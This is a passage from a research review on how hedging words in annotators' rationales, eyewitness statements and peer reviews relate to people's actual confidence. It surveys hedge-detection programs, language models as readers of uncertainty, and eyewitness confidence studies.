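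To see what each kind of difference does, suppose that group A has a baseline of 1 hedge and a slope of −0.5, and that a program reads everyone's hedges as if they belonged to group A. Ignoring noise, this is the confidence it would assign to members of group B:

| Felt confidence in group B | If the baseline is 0.8 hedges higher (*d* = 0.8, *f* = 0) | If the slope is flatter (*d* = 0, *f* = 0.3) |
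|---|---|---|
| 55% | 39% | 67% |
| 75% | 59% | 75% |
| 95% | 79% | 83% |

With the higher baseline, the program underestimates the confidence of everyone in group B by 16 points. Subtracting 0.8 from their hedge counts would fix this. With the flatter slope, the program overestimates their confidence in doubtful judgments and underestimates it in confident ones. The average error over these three levels is zero, so a developer who compared only the groups' average weights would miss the problem.

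The test needs enough annotators as well as enough rationales. Suppose that baselines within each group have a standard deviation of 0.7 hedges and that every annotator supplies 50 rated judgments. The developer would then need a little over 30 annotators per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 hedges between the groups' average baselines. The calculation must also treat each person's judgments as related, for example by giving every annotator a separate baseline. Otherwise, a few people who hedge heavily and wrote hundreds of rationales could make it look as if the cultures differ.

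The test also assumes that the groups use the confidence scale in the same way. If people in group B avoid the top of the scale, they will give lower ratings than people in group A who feel equally sure, and the equation will treat some judgments as equally confident when they aren't. For items with checkable answers, the developer could instead let annotators choose between winning £10 if their judgment is right and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning £10. The chance at which an annotator has no preference between the two gives their confidence without any hedges or rating scales.

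Bilingual annotators could help separate language from culture. If the same people judged similar items in both languages and rated their confidence each time, a difference in hedging at equal confidence would come from the language or its conventions, not from differences between annotators. Jadoulle and Paquot had the paired texts for such a comparison, but not the confidence ratings.

### Annotators missing from the research

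None of these studies compared annotators' hedges with their own confidence in more than one language or country. The writers were mostly students and academics, and the readers assigned numbers to other people's words. None included paid annotators who explain their choices in a second language, though these annotators may do much of the work on an international project.

The choice of languages is narrow too. Terranova and colleagues acknowledge that all seven languages in their study have plenty of digital text and speakers who are easy to recruit. The Eritrean students are the only African group in the comparisons above. People who grow up using English alongside other languages in countries such as India, Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines fit neither of the usual categories, since they are not foreign learners and may not hedge like British or American writers. A developer would have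 to collect confidence ratings from these groups before using a conversion table, because no result shows whether the table would overestimate or underestimate their confidence.

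## Software that finds and scores hedges

HelpSteer3 contains more than 120,000 written justifications. Few developers could pay people to read that many and judge how sure each writer sounded, so most need a program. The simplest programs count words from a list. Others learn from labelled examples to mark the uncertain parts of a text or score each sentence. Almost all measure how sure a text sounds, which may differ from how sure its writer was.

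### Word lists

A word-list program takes a text, compares its words with lists of hedges and boosters, and outputs the number of matches, often divided by the length of the text. In the earlier example of a rationale about visa rules, it would find two hedges ("I think" and "may") and one booster ("clearly"). Anyone can check how it got that result, and it treats every text in the same way. But it ignores context, which leads to errors like these:

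| Sentence | Program's count | Correct reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Users **can** cancel within 14 days." | One hedge | Users have permission to cancel, and the writer expresses no doubt |
| "**If** the user is under 18, Answer A is wrong." | One hedge | The writer is sure that A is wrong for these users |
| "Answer B gives a **clear** explanation." | One booster | The writer is praising the explanation |
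| "It isn't **clear** which answer is right." | One booster | The writer is in doubt |

The second error is probably common. In *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, by Pei and Jurgens (2021), trained annotators judged fewer than 10% of the conditions attached to scientific findings to be uncertain. But if "if" were removed from the list, the program would miss the doubt in "A is better, if I've understood the question".

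Lists also miss doubt that people express without the usual words. Pei and Jurgens give the example "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship", which has no hedges by their count but expresses strong uncertainty. An annotator might similarly write "I had to guess" or "I'm no lawyer".

*Beyond Sentiment* (Rocklage, He and colleagues, 2023) presents the Certainty Lexicon, a word-based measure of certainty in consumers' language. Consumers often write about products they have used, while annotators may be judging answers they can't check, so a developer would have to compare the lexicon's scores with annotators' own confidence ratings before using it to weight their feedback.

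### Marking uncertain sentences and spans

A trained classifier learns from sentences that people have already labelled, so it can use the words around a possible hedge. *The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task* (Farkas, Vincze and colleagues, 2010) describes a competition to build such classifiers, which 23 teams entered. It was held at CoNLL, a conference on computational linguistics. One task was to label whole sentences as factual or uncertain. The other was to find each hedge and mark its scope, the part of the sentence it applies to.

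One example in the labelling guidelines is "Mild bladder wall thickening raises the question of cystitis." The hedge is "raises the question of", although neither "raises" nor "question" is a hedge by itself. Its scope includes "cystitis" but not the thickening, so the thickening is stated as fact and only the diagnosis is in doubt. In the visa rationale, a program of this kind should mark "may be out of date" as uncertain and leave "clearly covers the visa rules" unmarked, which would separate doubt about the fee from doubt about the choice.

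Most teams' programs first classified each word as part of a hedge or not, using features such as the word itself, its part of speech and its neighbours. They labelled a sentence uncertain if they found at least one hedge in it. For each hedge, they typically went through the sentence again to predict the first and last words of its scope.

The table shows the best result on each task. Precision is the share of the program's marks that were correct, and recall is the share of all correct marks that the program found. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high.

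| Task | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain sentences in biology papers | 85.0% | 87.7% | 86.4 |
| Uncertain sentences in Wikipedia | 72.0% | 51.7% | 60.2 |
| Hedges and their scope in biology papers | 59.6% | 55.2% | 57.3 |

The biology test contained 5,003 sentences, of which 790 were uncertain. The best program found about 693 of these and wrongly marked about 122 others. The scores for scope understate how well the programs did, because a program got credit only if it matched the exact hedge and both ends of its scope. Including a citation in brackets could make an otherwise correct answer wrong. All these results predate modern language models, so a classifier trained today would probably do better.

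A better classifier would still reproduce the definition of uncertainty used to label its training data. The Wikipedia labels were for "weasel words", which make vague or unsupported claims sound important. Farkas and colleagues list "clearly", "obviously" and "excellent" as typical examples, alongside "possibly" and "perhaps". A classifier trained on these labels might mark "Answer A is clearly better" as uncertain because of the word "clearly", even though the writer sounds sure and has only failed to give evidence. The biology labels are closer to what a developer needs, although their typical hedges include "can" and even "or".

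The labels don't record strength either. The biology data marks both "probable" and "unsure" as hedges, so a sentence with either word is just labeled uncertain. A developer who wanted weights for each hedge would have to get them from another source.

*HedgePeer* (2022) applies the same approach to feedback. It is a dataset of comments from openly published peer reviews, with each hedge and its span marked, and is more than five times larger than earlier hedge datasets from other fields. One classifier trained on it learns to find hedges and their spans while also learning to recognise parts of speech and sentiment intensity. These extra tasks could help it use context, for example to tell the hedge "may" from the month of May.

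*HedgePeer* is meant to estimate reviewers' conviction from their words, partly because their self-reported confidence scores are often biased or badly calibrated. But its labels mark where the hedges are and don't measure how sure the reviewers felt.

### Scoring a sentence's certainty

A program can also learn to predict how certain a whole sentence sounds, instead of looking for hedges. Pei and Jurgens built one for scientific findings from news stories and the abstracts of research papers. After an hour of training and then several practice rounds, their annotators rated each finding on a six-point scale of certainty. At least two people rated each of the first 1,000 findings, and their agreement was 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That is good for this kind of task, but even trained readers often disagreed.

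The number of hedges in a finding correlated with its rated certainty at 0.55, ignoring the sign. Hedge counts therefore accounted for about 30% of the variation in the ratings (0.55² ≈ 0.30). They might account for less in ordinary text, because Pei and Jurgens chose the first batch so that half of the findings contained a hedge.

They then trained several programs to predict the ratings and tested them on new findings. The last column shows the correlation between predictions and ratings for a random sample, which is more like ordinary text.

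| Information the program used | All test findings | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| How often each hedge occurs | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| How often each word of any kind occurs | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| The whole sentence, read by SciBERT | 0.63 | 0.57 |

SciBERT is a language model trained on scientific papers. The program that used only hedges failed completely, even though the simple hedge count correlated moderately with the ratings. Pei and Jurgens attribute the failure mainly to how few findings contained hedges. The program also had to learn a separate value for each hedge, which is difficult when many hedges are rare. A developer with a few hundred labelled rationales would face the same problem and might do better with a simple count.

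A single score can hide which part of a sentence is uncertain. Pei and Jurgens therefore had annotators label six aspects of each finding, including its numbers and the probability that something is true. Findings with uncertain numbers, such as "approximately 250 individuals", sounded only slightly less certain overall, while those with an uncertain probability, such as "could possibly cure cancer", sounded much less certain. This fits the linguists' distinction between approximators and shields, and suggests that readers partly make the same distinction.

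Pei and Jurgens used SciBERT's scores to compare 6,586 findings in news stories with the same findings in abstracts. On average, the news versions sounded less certain, which contradicts earlier claims that journalists exaggerate certainty. Random errors in the scores mostly cancel out over thousands of sentences, but they matter much more if a developer uses a score to weight a single rationale.

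### Converting hedges to numbers

Some recent tools give a probability instead of a position on a certainty scale. The simplest is a lookup table such as the one in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, which has values for 115 markers, based on an average of 336 human ratings each. If a text contains several markers, the program averages their values. In the visa rationale, it would average "I think" with "may", although they apply to different claims.

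The researchers tested the table on hedged answers from two language models. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer would get a higher confidence value than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. The table beat guessing in seven of eight tests, but did worse than guessing on GPT-4o's answers to school mathematics problems.

They then discarded the human values and learned new ones from the models' answers. Their method, VOCAL, adjusts the value of each marker until the averages best predict which answers are correct. It also keeps the values of similar phrases close together, so that a rare phrase such as "faint chance" doesn't get an extreme value from a handful of answers. A developer could do the same with annotators' judgments on items with known answers, but the resulting values would estimate how accurate the annotators are, not how confident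 they feel. If an annotator says "definitely" when certain but is right only 60% of the time, the method would move the value of "definitely" towards 60%.

In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) trained a small program, which they call a mapper, to read a whole sentence and give it a confidence score from 0 to 100. To get training data, they asked four language models to answer 200 factual questions at five levels of confidence, from firm statements to refusals. They then paid online workers to rate a sample of 10,000 of the resulting sentences, with five ratings per sentence. The workers had to judge only an answer's wording and tone, not whether it was correct.

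Tao and colleagues then removed ratings that looked unreliable. They identified workers who had consistently scored refusals 0, as instructed, and calculated the average and standard deviation of these workers' ratings at each confidence level. They kept only ratings within one standard deviation of the average, which left 12,762 of the 50,000. They tested the mapper on the 1,622 sentences that still had at least three ratings.

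| Method | Mean squared error | Typical error (square root) |
|---|---|---|
| Mapper trained on human ratings | 50.68 | 7.1 points |
| Mapper trained on language models' labels | 85.19 | 9.2 points |
| GPT-5, asked for a score directly | 183.23 | 13.5 points |

The mapper is also far cheaper and faster than GPT-5. But its error would be larger than the reported 7 points for an ordinary reader. If all the ratings had followed the same bell curve as those of the selected workers, the filter would have kept about 68% of them, but it kept only 26%. Some of the discarded ratings were surely careless, but others may have come from people who read the hedges differently. The mapper was also trained on the same survey used to test it, while GPT-5 had no chance to learn how these workers used the scale.

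Most of the test sentences expressed moderate confidence, and only 64 were at the highest level, so the overall error shows little about how the mapper handles firm statements. Tao and colleagues point out that a single average can mislead. They consider both 30% and 70% reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple".

### A distribution for each phrase

One way to keep such disagreement is to store a distribution of readings for each phrase instead of an average. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, a paper from May 2026, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) use the Beta distribution, a family of curves over the range from 0 to 1. Two positive numbers, α and β, determine its shape. The height of the curve at a confidence of *x* is proportional to

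*x*^(α − 1) × (1 − *x*)^(β − 1).

The mean is α ÷ (α + β). The sum α + β is called the concentration, and it is higher when readings are closer together. As an invented example, suppose three readers take "probably" to mean 60%, 70% and 80%, and take "I'd say" to mean 50%, 70% and 90%. Both phrases have a mean *m* of 0.7, but the variance *v* of the readings (the square of their standard deviation) is 0.01 for "probably" and 0.04 for "I'd say". A simple way to fit the distribution is to calculate the concentration as

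α + β = *m* × (1 − *m*) ÷ *v* − 1,

and then multiply it by *m* to get α.

| Phrase | Mean | Concentration | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "probably" | 0.7 | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| "I'd say" | 0.7 | 4.25 | 2.98 | 1.28 |

A lookup table would give both phrases 70%. The Beta distributions show that readers agree much more about "probably", so a developer might trust the number more for that word. But a Beta curve can't have two peaks between 0 and 1. If half of all readers took a phrase to mean 10% and half took it to mean 50%, the fitted curve would have a mean of 30%, which none of them chose. This is a drawback for words like "possible", which can split readers into groups.

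Yeh and colleagues built their list of phrases almost entirely with language models. One model supplied hedging phrases, and another wrote 20 sentences for each phrase from templates such as "The movie is good." Each of three small models scored every sentence three times, giving up to 180 scores per phrase. The researchers then fitted a curve to each phrase's scores, using a more elaborate method than the one above. The spread of each curve therefore shows how much the scores varied between sentences and models, not how much human readers disagree.

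Yeh and colleagues checked the scoring models against human ratings that Tao and colleagues had collected, and found a correlation of 0.845. This is encouraging, but the scoring instructions already included human ratings of hedging phrases from the same dataset, so the test was not fully independent.

The two projects also score sentences with no marker differently. Yeh and colleagues told their models to score these towards 100. In one of Tao and colleagues' examples, five workers gave a plain statement about where two people first met an average of 78, while a statement with "I'm positive that" got 90. Switching tools could therefore change the weight a developer gives to every unhedged rationale. Teigen and Juanchich's results suggest a third answer, that a plain statement sounds surer than one with "I am certain".

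Neither tool has been tested against human writers' own confidence, which is the test that matters most for weighting feedback. Language models wrote the sentences, and people or models read and scored them. Researchers have collected eyewitnesses' own words together with their confidence ratings, but not for these tools.

### Language models as readers

A developer can also ask a general language model, instead of a specialized tool, how confident each writer sounds. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, compared ten models with 94 people in the United States. They put 14 phrases in sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets", and asked how probable the speaker thought the statement was. Nobody could know whether Maria's boss had two pets, so readers had to judge mostly from the phrase.

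The main score was the chance that an answer would match a randomly chosen person's answer. The average person scored 17.6%, and always giving the most popular answer would have scored 27.6%. Google's Gemini scored 25.4% and GPT-4 scored 24.4%. Seven of the ten models did significantly better than the average person, and the two weakest scored 11.1% and 8.1%.

Typical answers score higher, and the models' answers varied less than people's, so this result doesn't show that the models understand individual speakers better than people do. A model that gives the usual reading of "probably" will misread a writer who uses the word in an unusual way.

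The models did worse when Belem and colleagues repeated the experiment with well-known facts and false versions of them. The question was still what the speaker believed, so the truth of the statement shouldn't have mattered. Yet the six best models' answers were 7.0 points lower on average for false statements than for true ones. For "possible", the gap was 49.5 points. People showed a much smaller difference.

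This bias is a serious problem for weighting feedback. Suppose one annotator writes "A is probably right", another writes "B is probably right", and the model that scores them rates A as more likely. It might score the first "probably" as 75% and the second as 68%. Over many such pairs, the weights would move the result towards the model's own answer, although the developer collected the feedback to find out what people thought.

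One possible remedy is to hide the content, for example by showing the model only "[Answer 1] is probably right". The models' good results on statements they couldn't check suggest that this would help. But the model would also lose any reasons in the rationale, which can reveal more about the writer's confidence than the hedge does.

More recent models still differ from people in how they read some words. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* tested 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 11 expressions without any surrounding sentence. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people in older studies but gave most of them higher probabilities. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people. Asking for an explanation made most models' answers more consistent but made the models differ more from one another.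 It also sometimes led to absurd answers, as when one model gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% because it had estimated how likely anyone was to type the question.

The researchers also tested whether each model used words consistently. They gave the model a number, asked for a phrase to describe it, and then asked separately what number the phrase meant. The two numbers differed by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 points for Claude Opus 4.5. For two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the average differences were 27.0 and 27.7 points, slightly more than the roughly 25 points that would result from always answering 50.

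Yeh and colleagues used three models to score phrases, two of which are closely related to these small models. The instructions included human-rated examples, which probably helped, since the models' combined scores agreed fairly well with people's. A developer who used a similar model without such examples could get scores that barely reflect the annotators' words.

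## Confidence in a person's own words: evidence from eyewitnesses

Eyewitness research offers an unusually direct test of whether people's words show how confident they are. Psychologists show people a video of a staged crime and then a lineup, often six photographs, and ask them to pick out the culprit. Each witness describes their confidence in their own words and rates it as a number. The researchers know who the culprit is, so they can also check whether the witness was right. They therefore have a verbal description, a numerical rating and a measure of accuracy for the same judgment, and annotation datasets rarely contain all three.

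Police forces need this research because they usually ask witnesses to state their confidence in words, while researchers have mostly measured it in numbers. Greenspan, Lyman and Heaton (2024) report in *Assessing Verbal Eyewitness Confidence Statements Using Natural Language Processing* that misidentification contributed to more than 900 of the roughly 3,300 exonerations on record in the United States. In nearly all of those cases, a witness had testified to being highly confident.

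Witnesses describe their confidence in many ways. Pennekamp, Mansour and Batstone (2024), in *Variability in verbal eyewitness confidence*, collected confidence statements from 1,099 people who had picked someone from a lineup. The witnesses gave 781 different responses, which the researchers reduced to 132 distinct statements. About a third of the witnesses included a number, such as "80%", although they could use any words.

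### Sorting statements by confidence

Greenspan and colleagues trained a program to sort such statements into low (0–25%), medium (26–74%) and high (75–100%) confidence. They started with RoBERTa, a fairly small language model from 2019 that had already learned general patterns of English from a large amount of text. They then trained it further on witnesses' statements from three studies, using each witness's own rating as the correct answer. If a witness wrote "pretty certain" and gave a rating of 60%, the correct answer was "medium". They also added 115 made-up statements containing numbers, so that the model would learn to classify statements like "I am 80% sure".

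They tested the model on 4,541 witnesses from four other studies. The last column gives what they call the practical maximum, the best score any program could get from the words alone.

| Witnesses in the study | Correct level out of three | Correct on high or not high | Practical maximum for three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 | 72.9% | 77.1% | 97.5% |
| 246 | 65.9% | 77.6% | 99.5% |
| 1,678 | 68.7% | 83.6% | 90.4% |
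| 2,499 | 72.6% | 83.7% | 85.4% |
| All 4,541 | 70.8% | 83.1% | |

The maximum is below 100% because people use the same words for different levels of confidence. Suppose ten witnesses write "pretty confident", and six of them rate their confidence at 80% while four rate it at 60%. Any program that has only the words, even a far better language model, must give all ten the same answer, so it can be right about at most six of them.

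The true limit is probably lower than the table's figures. If only one witness in a study uses a particular wording, nobody else's rating can conflict with theirs, so that wording counts as perfectly predictable. Small studies have fewer repeated wordings, which probably explains why their maximums are close to 100%. The largest study gives the most realistic figure, and in that study the model reached 85% of the maximum.

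Some of the model's mistakes were also small. A witness who is 70% sure counts as medium confidence and one who is 80% sure counts as high, so the model can put a statement in the wrong category even if it is off by only a few points.

It is harder to tell how 71% compares with guessing, because the main text doesn't give the share of witnesses at each confidence level. If each level accounted for a third of witnesses, a program that always answered "high" would be right a third of the time, and 71% would be impressive. But if two-thirds of witnesses were highly confident, 71% would be barely better than that program's score. Greenspan and colleagues compare their results with the practical maximum instead of this baseline.

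However, the model did separate accurate witnesses from inaccurate ones, which a program that always gave the same answer could not do. In the two larger studies, accuracy differed by more than 40 points between confidence levels. The accuracy implied by the model's categories was within 8 points of the accuracy at the same level of witnesses' own ratings. In the two smaller studies, highly confident witnesses were only about 13 points more accurate than those with either medium or low confidence, and the model's categories showed a similarly weak pattern.

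In the two larger studies, adding witnesses' own confidence levels to the model's categories improved predictions of accuracy, so the categories still missed some of the information in those levels. Adding them made no significant difference in the smaller studies, but those studies had few witnesses and little connection between confidence and accuracy to detect.

These accuracy figures apply only to witnesses who picked someone from a lineup that contained the culprit. In a real case, the suspect in the lineup may be innocent. The researchers also tested the model on 35 phrases that real witnesses had used in Sacramento, and it gave clearly different results for phrases that human raters had classed as low, medium and high confidence. This shows that the model can distinguish levels of confidence in real witnesses' language much as people do, but not that it can identify which witnesses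 are right.

### Confidence entropy

The model gives a probability for each level as well as a final answer. Greenspan and colleagues used these probabilities to measure how vague a statement is, borrowing a formula from information theory. If *p*(*k*) is the probability that a statement belongs to level *k*, its confidence entropy is

−Σ *p*(*k*) × log₂ *p*(*k*),

where the sum covers low, medium and high. The entropy is 0 if the model puts all the probability on one level, and about 1.58 if it gives each level a third.

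One witness said that they did not recognise anyone but that it was "absolutely possible he's there". The model gave this statement a 20% chance of being high confidence, 42% of being medium and 37% of being low (the figures don't add up to 100% because of rounding). Its entropy is therefore

−(0.20 × log₂ 0.20 + 0.42 × log₂ 0.42 + 0.37 × log₂ 0.37) ≈ 0.46 + 0.53 + 0.53 = 1.52,

which is close to the maximum. Another witness remembered the man's face and was "completely, 100% confident". The model was 99% sure that this was high confidence, so the entropy was only 0.10.

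The statement "I have no idea, I just guessed" expresses low confidence but should have low entropy, because the witness is clearly unsure. Greenspan and colleagues suggest that entropy measures how well witnesses feel they can assess their own accuracy. But it also depends on where the researchers drew the boundaries between confidence levels. If everybody used "pretty sure" to mean 70% to 80% confidence, the phrase would be quite precise, but its entropy would be high because the boundary between medium and high confidence is in the middle of that range.

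The researchers tested whether entropy helps predict accuracy in the two larger studies. Among highly confident witnesses, those who made vaguer statements were less accurate. But once the researchers controlled for each witness's exact confidence rating, entropy did not significantly improve the predictions in one study. In the other, it was barely significant and explained only about 0.2% of the remaining variation in accuracy. Entropy may therefore be useful when there is no confidence rating, but there is little evidence that it adds much to one.

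### Words compared with numbers

Palo Alto University's *Making Determinations About the Accuracy of Eyewitnesses’ Identifications of Criminal Suspects* summarises an experiment by Smalarz, Yang and Wells, which also supplied one of the datasets above. They had 4,795 people watch a mock crime and respond to a lineup. Another 456 people then read witnesses' verbal statements and estimated, as a number, how confident the witnesses were. These estimates predicted accuracy about as well as the witnesses' own ratings, in both easier and harder viewing conditions.

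The readers consistently underestimated the witnesses' confidence, but by about the same amount for accurate and inaccurate witnesses. Their estimates could therefore still rank witnesses well.

Smalarz and colleagues also found that about 95% of suspect identifications were right when witnesses were at least 80% confident. Greenspan and colleagues found a lower figure, 86%, for highly confident witnesses in the same data because they counted it as a mistake when a witness picked one of the innocent people who fill out a lineup. The 95% covers only witnesses who picked the suspect.

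Witnesses who rated their confidence at 80% or higher described themselves as anything from "absolutely" to "somewhat" confident. That range would have made it hard to write a fixed list of "high confidence" words, and a reader who took "somewhat confident" as a sign of doubt would have misjudged some of them.

A review of earlier work, *Assessing the Effect of Eyewitness Identification Confidence Assessment Method*, likewise reports that researchers had consistently found no significant difference between words and numbers in how well they predict accuracy. The evidence was fairly thin, since the review describes the literature as small. *The relationship between confidence and accuracy* compared word-only scales with scales that combined words and numbers, and found that the type of scale made no difference at the highest level of confidence. Its witnesses chose from two or four fixed options,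 so the study doesn't show that free descriptions work equally well.

Witnesses' words and their numerical confidence ratings can predict accuracy equally well but be wrong about different witnesses. If so, combining them will work better than using either alone. In *The language of accurate and inaccurate eyewitnesses*, Seale-Carlisle, Grabman and Dodson (2022) used machine learning to identify language that accurate witnesses use more often than inaccurate ones. They found that adding witnesses' statements to their confidence ratings and response times improved predictions of their accuracy.

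One possible explanation is that a coarse scale kept people from reporting their confidence precisely. A later study by Seale-Carlisle, Grabman and colleagues (2024), *A comparison between numeric confidence ratings and verbal confidence statements*, tested scales with 3, 6, 21 and 101 points. Finer scales predicted accuracy better than coarse ones, but witnesses' words still contained information that the ratings lacked. The researchers concluded that police should collect both.

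That extra information may not have come from hedges. Greenspan and colleagues note that the statements in the 2022 study included witnesses' reasons as well as how sure they said they were. A witness who writes "I'm fairly sure, he had the same scar" has given both a hedge and a reason, and the program could learn from either. So the results support collecting a written explanation along with a rating, but they don't show that the hedges in the explanation add information beyond the rating.

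Seale-Carlisle and colleagues also found that the language of people who were good at recognising faces was a better guide to their accuracy than the language of people who were bad at it. If annotation works the same way, a developer will learn less from the wording of weak annotators than from that of skilled ones, even though the weak annotators' work is where the developer most needs to find mistakes.

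### Reasons that make a witness less convincing

In 2015 Dodson and Dobolyi found that readers judged a confident witness to be less sure if the witness gave a visible feature as a reason, as in "I am positive. I remember his chin". They called this the featural justification effect. At first they thought that the reason led readers to misunderstand how confident the witness was.

Dodson and Dobolyi (2017), in *Judging guilt and accuracy*, tested and rejected that explanation. They gave some participants statements that expressed confidence in numbers, such as "I am 100% certain", which leave little room for misunderstanding. Mentioning a visible feature reduced participants' belief that the suspect was guilty by about as much as it did when the confidence was in words.

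In another experiment, 240 people saw lineups with the witness's choice marked, and estimated how accurate the witness was. These are their average estimates:

| What the witness gives as a reason | Witness is 100% sure | Witness is 80% sure |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | 87% | 69% |
| Something nobody else can check, such as "I would never forget him" | 86% | 67% |
| A visible feature, such as "I remember his nose" | 64% | 55% |

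People thought a witness who was 100% sure and mentioned a facial feature was less accurate than one who was only 80% sure and gave no reason. Dodson and Dobolyi suggest that people judge whether the feature would help to identify someone. In a fair lineup nobody has an unusual nose, so remembering the suspect's nose sounds like a poor reason for choosing him. People accept a statement like "I would never forget him" because they can't check it.

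A final experiment supported this. Mentioning a feature lowered the witness's perceived accuracy by about 19 points when participants could see the whole lineup, by 14 when they saw only the suspect's face, and by 7 when they saw no face. Cash and Lane's experiments, which Palo Alto University's *Contextual information influences lineup identification statements* summarises, also fit the explanation, because the effect disappeared when the suspect had a distinctive feature, such as very bushy eyebrows.

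It isn't clear that people are right to discount these witnesses. Dodson and Dobolyi point out that nobody had measured whether identifications based on a visible feature are less accurate. Other research has found that people recognise faces more accurately when they remember a specific feature than when a face just seems familiar, so readers may be discounting some of the more accurate witnesses.

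Advice from an AI system can reduce the effect for at least some people. Palo Alto University's *AI and Eyewitness Testimony* describes an experiment by Kelso and colleagues in which 1,010 people judged highly confident witnesses, and some of them also saw an AI's prediction of the witness's accuracy. The effect disappeared among people who considered the AI very useful but remained strong among those who distrusted it. This may show only that people who trusted the AI followed its predictions. The researchers left open whether the AI helps people tell correct identifications from incorrect ones.

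Readers of annotators' rationales could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose an annotator writes "I'm certain B is worse, because it gets the founding date wrong", and someone else scores how confident the annotator was. A scorer who thinks the date is unimportant may give a lower score, even though the annotator wrote that they were certain. Language models made a similar mistake in Belem and colleagues' experiment, when they gave lower numbers to speakers whose statements were false.

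### Confidence after feedback

Witnesses' confidence can also rise for reasons unrelated to their memory. *In your own words, how certain are you?* (Kenchel, Greenspan and colleagues, 2021) reports three studies in which a total of 1,396 people watched a mock crime. Some received feedback confirming their decision before they reported how confident they were. The feedback changed their confidence whether they expressed it in words, numbers or both, so asking for words does not protect against this effect.

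Confirming feedback can't improve an identification a witness has already made. If it makes mistaken witnesses sound sure, it weakens the link between witnesses' words and their accuracy. A program trained on witnesses who received no feedback will then overestimate the accuracy of those who did. In the dissertation *Understanding Verbal Confidence Statements*, Grabman (2022) found that classifiers generally judged witnesses' accuracy about as well as human evaluators or better, but tended to overestimate it when witnesses had received feedback.

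Annotators can get similar feedback if a form shows them how others voted or marks their answer correct after each test question. They might then write "clearly" because of the other votes, and a program that weighted their judgment by its wording would count the majority's opinion twice. Developers can avoid this by collecting the rationale and any confidence rating before showing annotators anything about other people's answers.

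### How far this applies to annotators

The eyewitness results show that a program can recover a rough level of confidence from free text without any information about the writer. Developers who have learned how each of their annotators expresses confidence could exceed the practical maximum, which applies only to programs that use the words alone. Police can rarely learn this about a witness, because most witnesses make only one identification.

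Annotation is also a harder case because many of the comparisons annotators make have no known answer, unlike the judgments witnesses make in these studies. A program therefore can't learn from those comparisons which words go with accuracy.

The biggest difference between the witnesses and most annotators is that researchers asked the witnesses how confident they were. A reply such as "I'm pretty sure" is almost entirely about confidence, and many witnesses even gave a number. Most annotators only have to explain their choice, so they may never mention how sure they are. A program that gets 71% of witnesses' statements right could do much worse on annotators' rationales.

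A recent memory experiment is closer to annotation because it asked people for reasons. In *Memory justifications provide valid indicators of retrieval accuracy across time* (Gamoran, Raz Groman and colleagues, 2025), 421 people studied two lists of 16 words and recalled one list after 90 seconds and the other after a day. For each word they recalled, participants explained why they believed it had been on the list, then rated their confidence from 1 to 6.

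The researchers counted tentative words, such as "if", "or" and "something", in each explanation. People used more of these words when they were less confident, but the counts correlated with the confidence ratings at only −0.155 and accounted for only about 2% of the variation in them. Words that express certainty, such as "really" and "of course", were an even poorer guide to confidence. They were rare, and people used them very slightly more often when they were less confident.

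The method may have weakened the correlation. The list of tentative words was broad, most explanations were short, and the correlation combined everyone's answers, so differences in personal style may have hidden a stronger relationship within each person's. But a developer who applied a standard word list to short rationales would have the same problems.

The explanations were much better at predicting accuracy. A program that used all the words in them, not just the tentative ones, would give a randomly chosen correct recall a higher score than an incorrect one 85% of the time. Participants' own confidence ratings would be higher for the correct recall 80% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours the program because it had learned from examples which words went with correct recalls. When participants could give a specific reason, such as having made up a story about a pearl necklace,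 94% of their recalls were correct, compared with 82% when they wrote something like "I just remembered it".

Reasons may be less useful when people report that they found nothing. Dobbins and Kantner (2019), in *The language of accurate recognition memory*, asked people to explain why they thought they had or hadn't seen an item before. The explanations predicted accuracy when people said they had seen the item, but not when they said it was new. People who don't remember an item have little to describe. Similarly, an annotator who writes "I couldn't find any mistakes" might have checked every claim or none of them, and gives no specific reason like "the second paragraph gets the dose wrong."

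## Unprompted hedges in peer reviews and annotators' reasons

Unlike eyewitnesses, peer reviewers and annotators usually hedge without being asked how confident they are. A developer who weights written feedback by its wording would have to rely on these unprompted hedges. The largest test of such hedges uses conference reviews, because some machine-learning conferences publish their reviews and ask reviewers to rate their confidence.

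### Hedged sentences in 34,000 reviews

In *Are the confidence scores of reviewers consistent with the review content?*, Wu, Xi and Zhang (2025) compared reviewers' wording with their confidence scores in about 34,000 reviews. Nearly 97% of the reviews came from five years of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and the rest from conferences on language processing. The scores ran from 1 ("an educated guess") to 5 ("absolutely certain") and averaged about 3.7.

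To find hedges in so much text, Wu and colleagues trained a classifier on 46,411 sentences from HedgePeer, the dataset of peer reviews with marked hedges. It correctly labelled 88% of another 5,802 sentences, but a program that never found a hedge would have scored about 74%. At a 12% error rate, a review of 25 sentences would have about three mistakes, and reviews of that length had only about four hedged sentences on average.

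The researchers removed some false positives by keeping a sentence only if it contained a word from a list of 378 hedges. But the list is very loose and includes boosters such as "clearly", "certainly" and "undoubtedly", as well as words such as "read" and "about" that usually express neither doubt nor certainty.

The first four columns of this table give their results. The last two follow from the others by simple division.

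| Confidence score | Words per review | Sentences per review | Hedged sentences | Share of sentences with a hedge | Hedged sentences per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | 12 | 2 | 17% | 8.4 |
| 2 | 354 | 18 | 3 | 17% | 8.5 |
| 3 | 435 | 22 | 3 | 14% | 6.9 |
| 4 | 492 | 25 | 4 | 16% | 8.1 |
| 5 | 511 | 27 | 5 | 19% | 9.8 |

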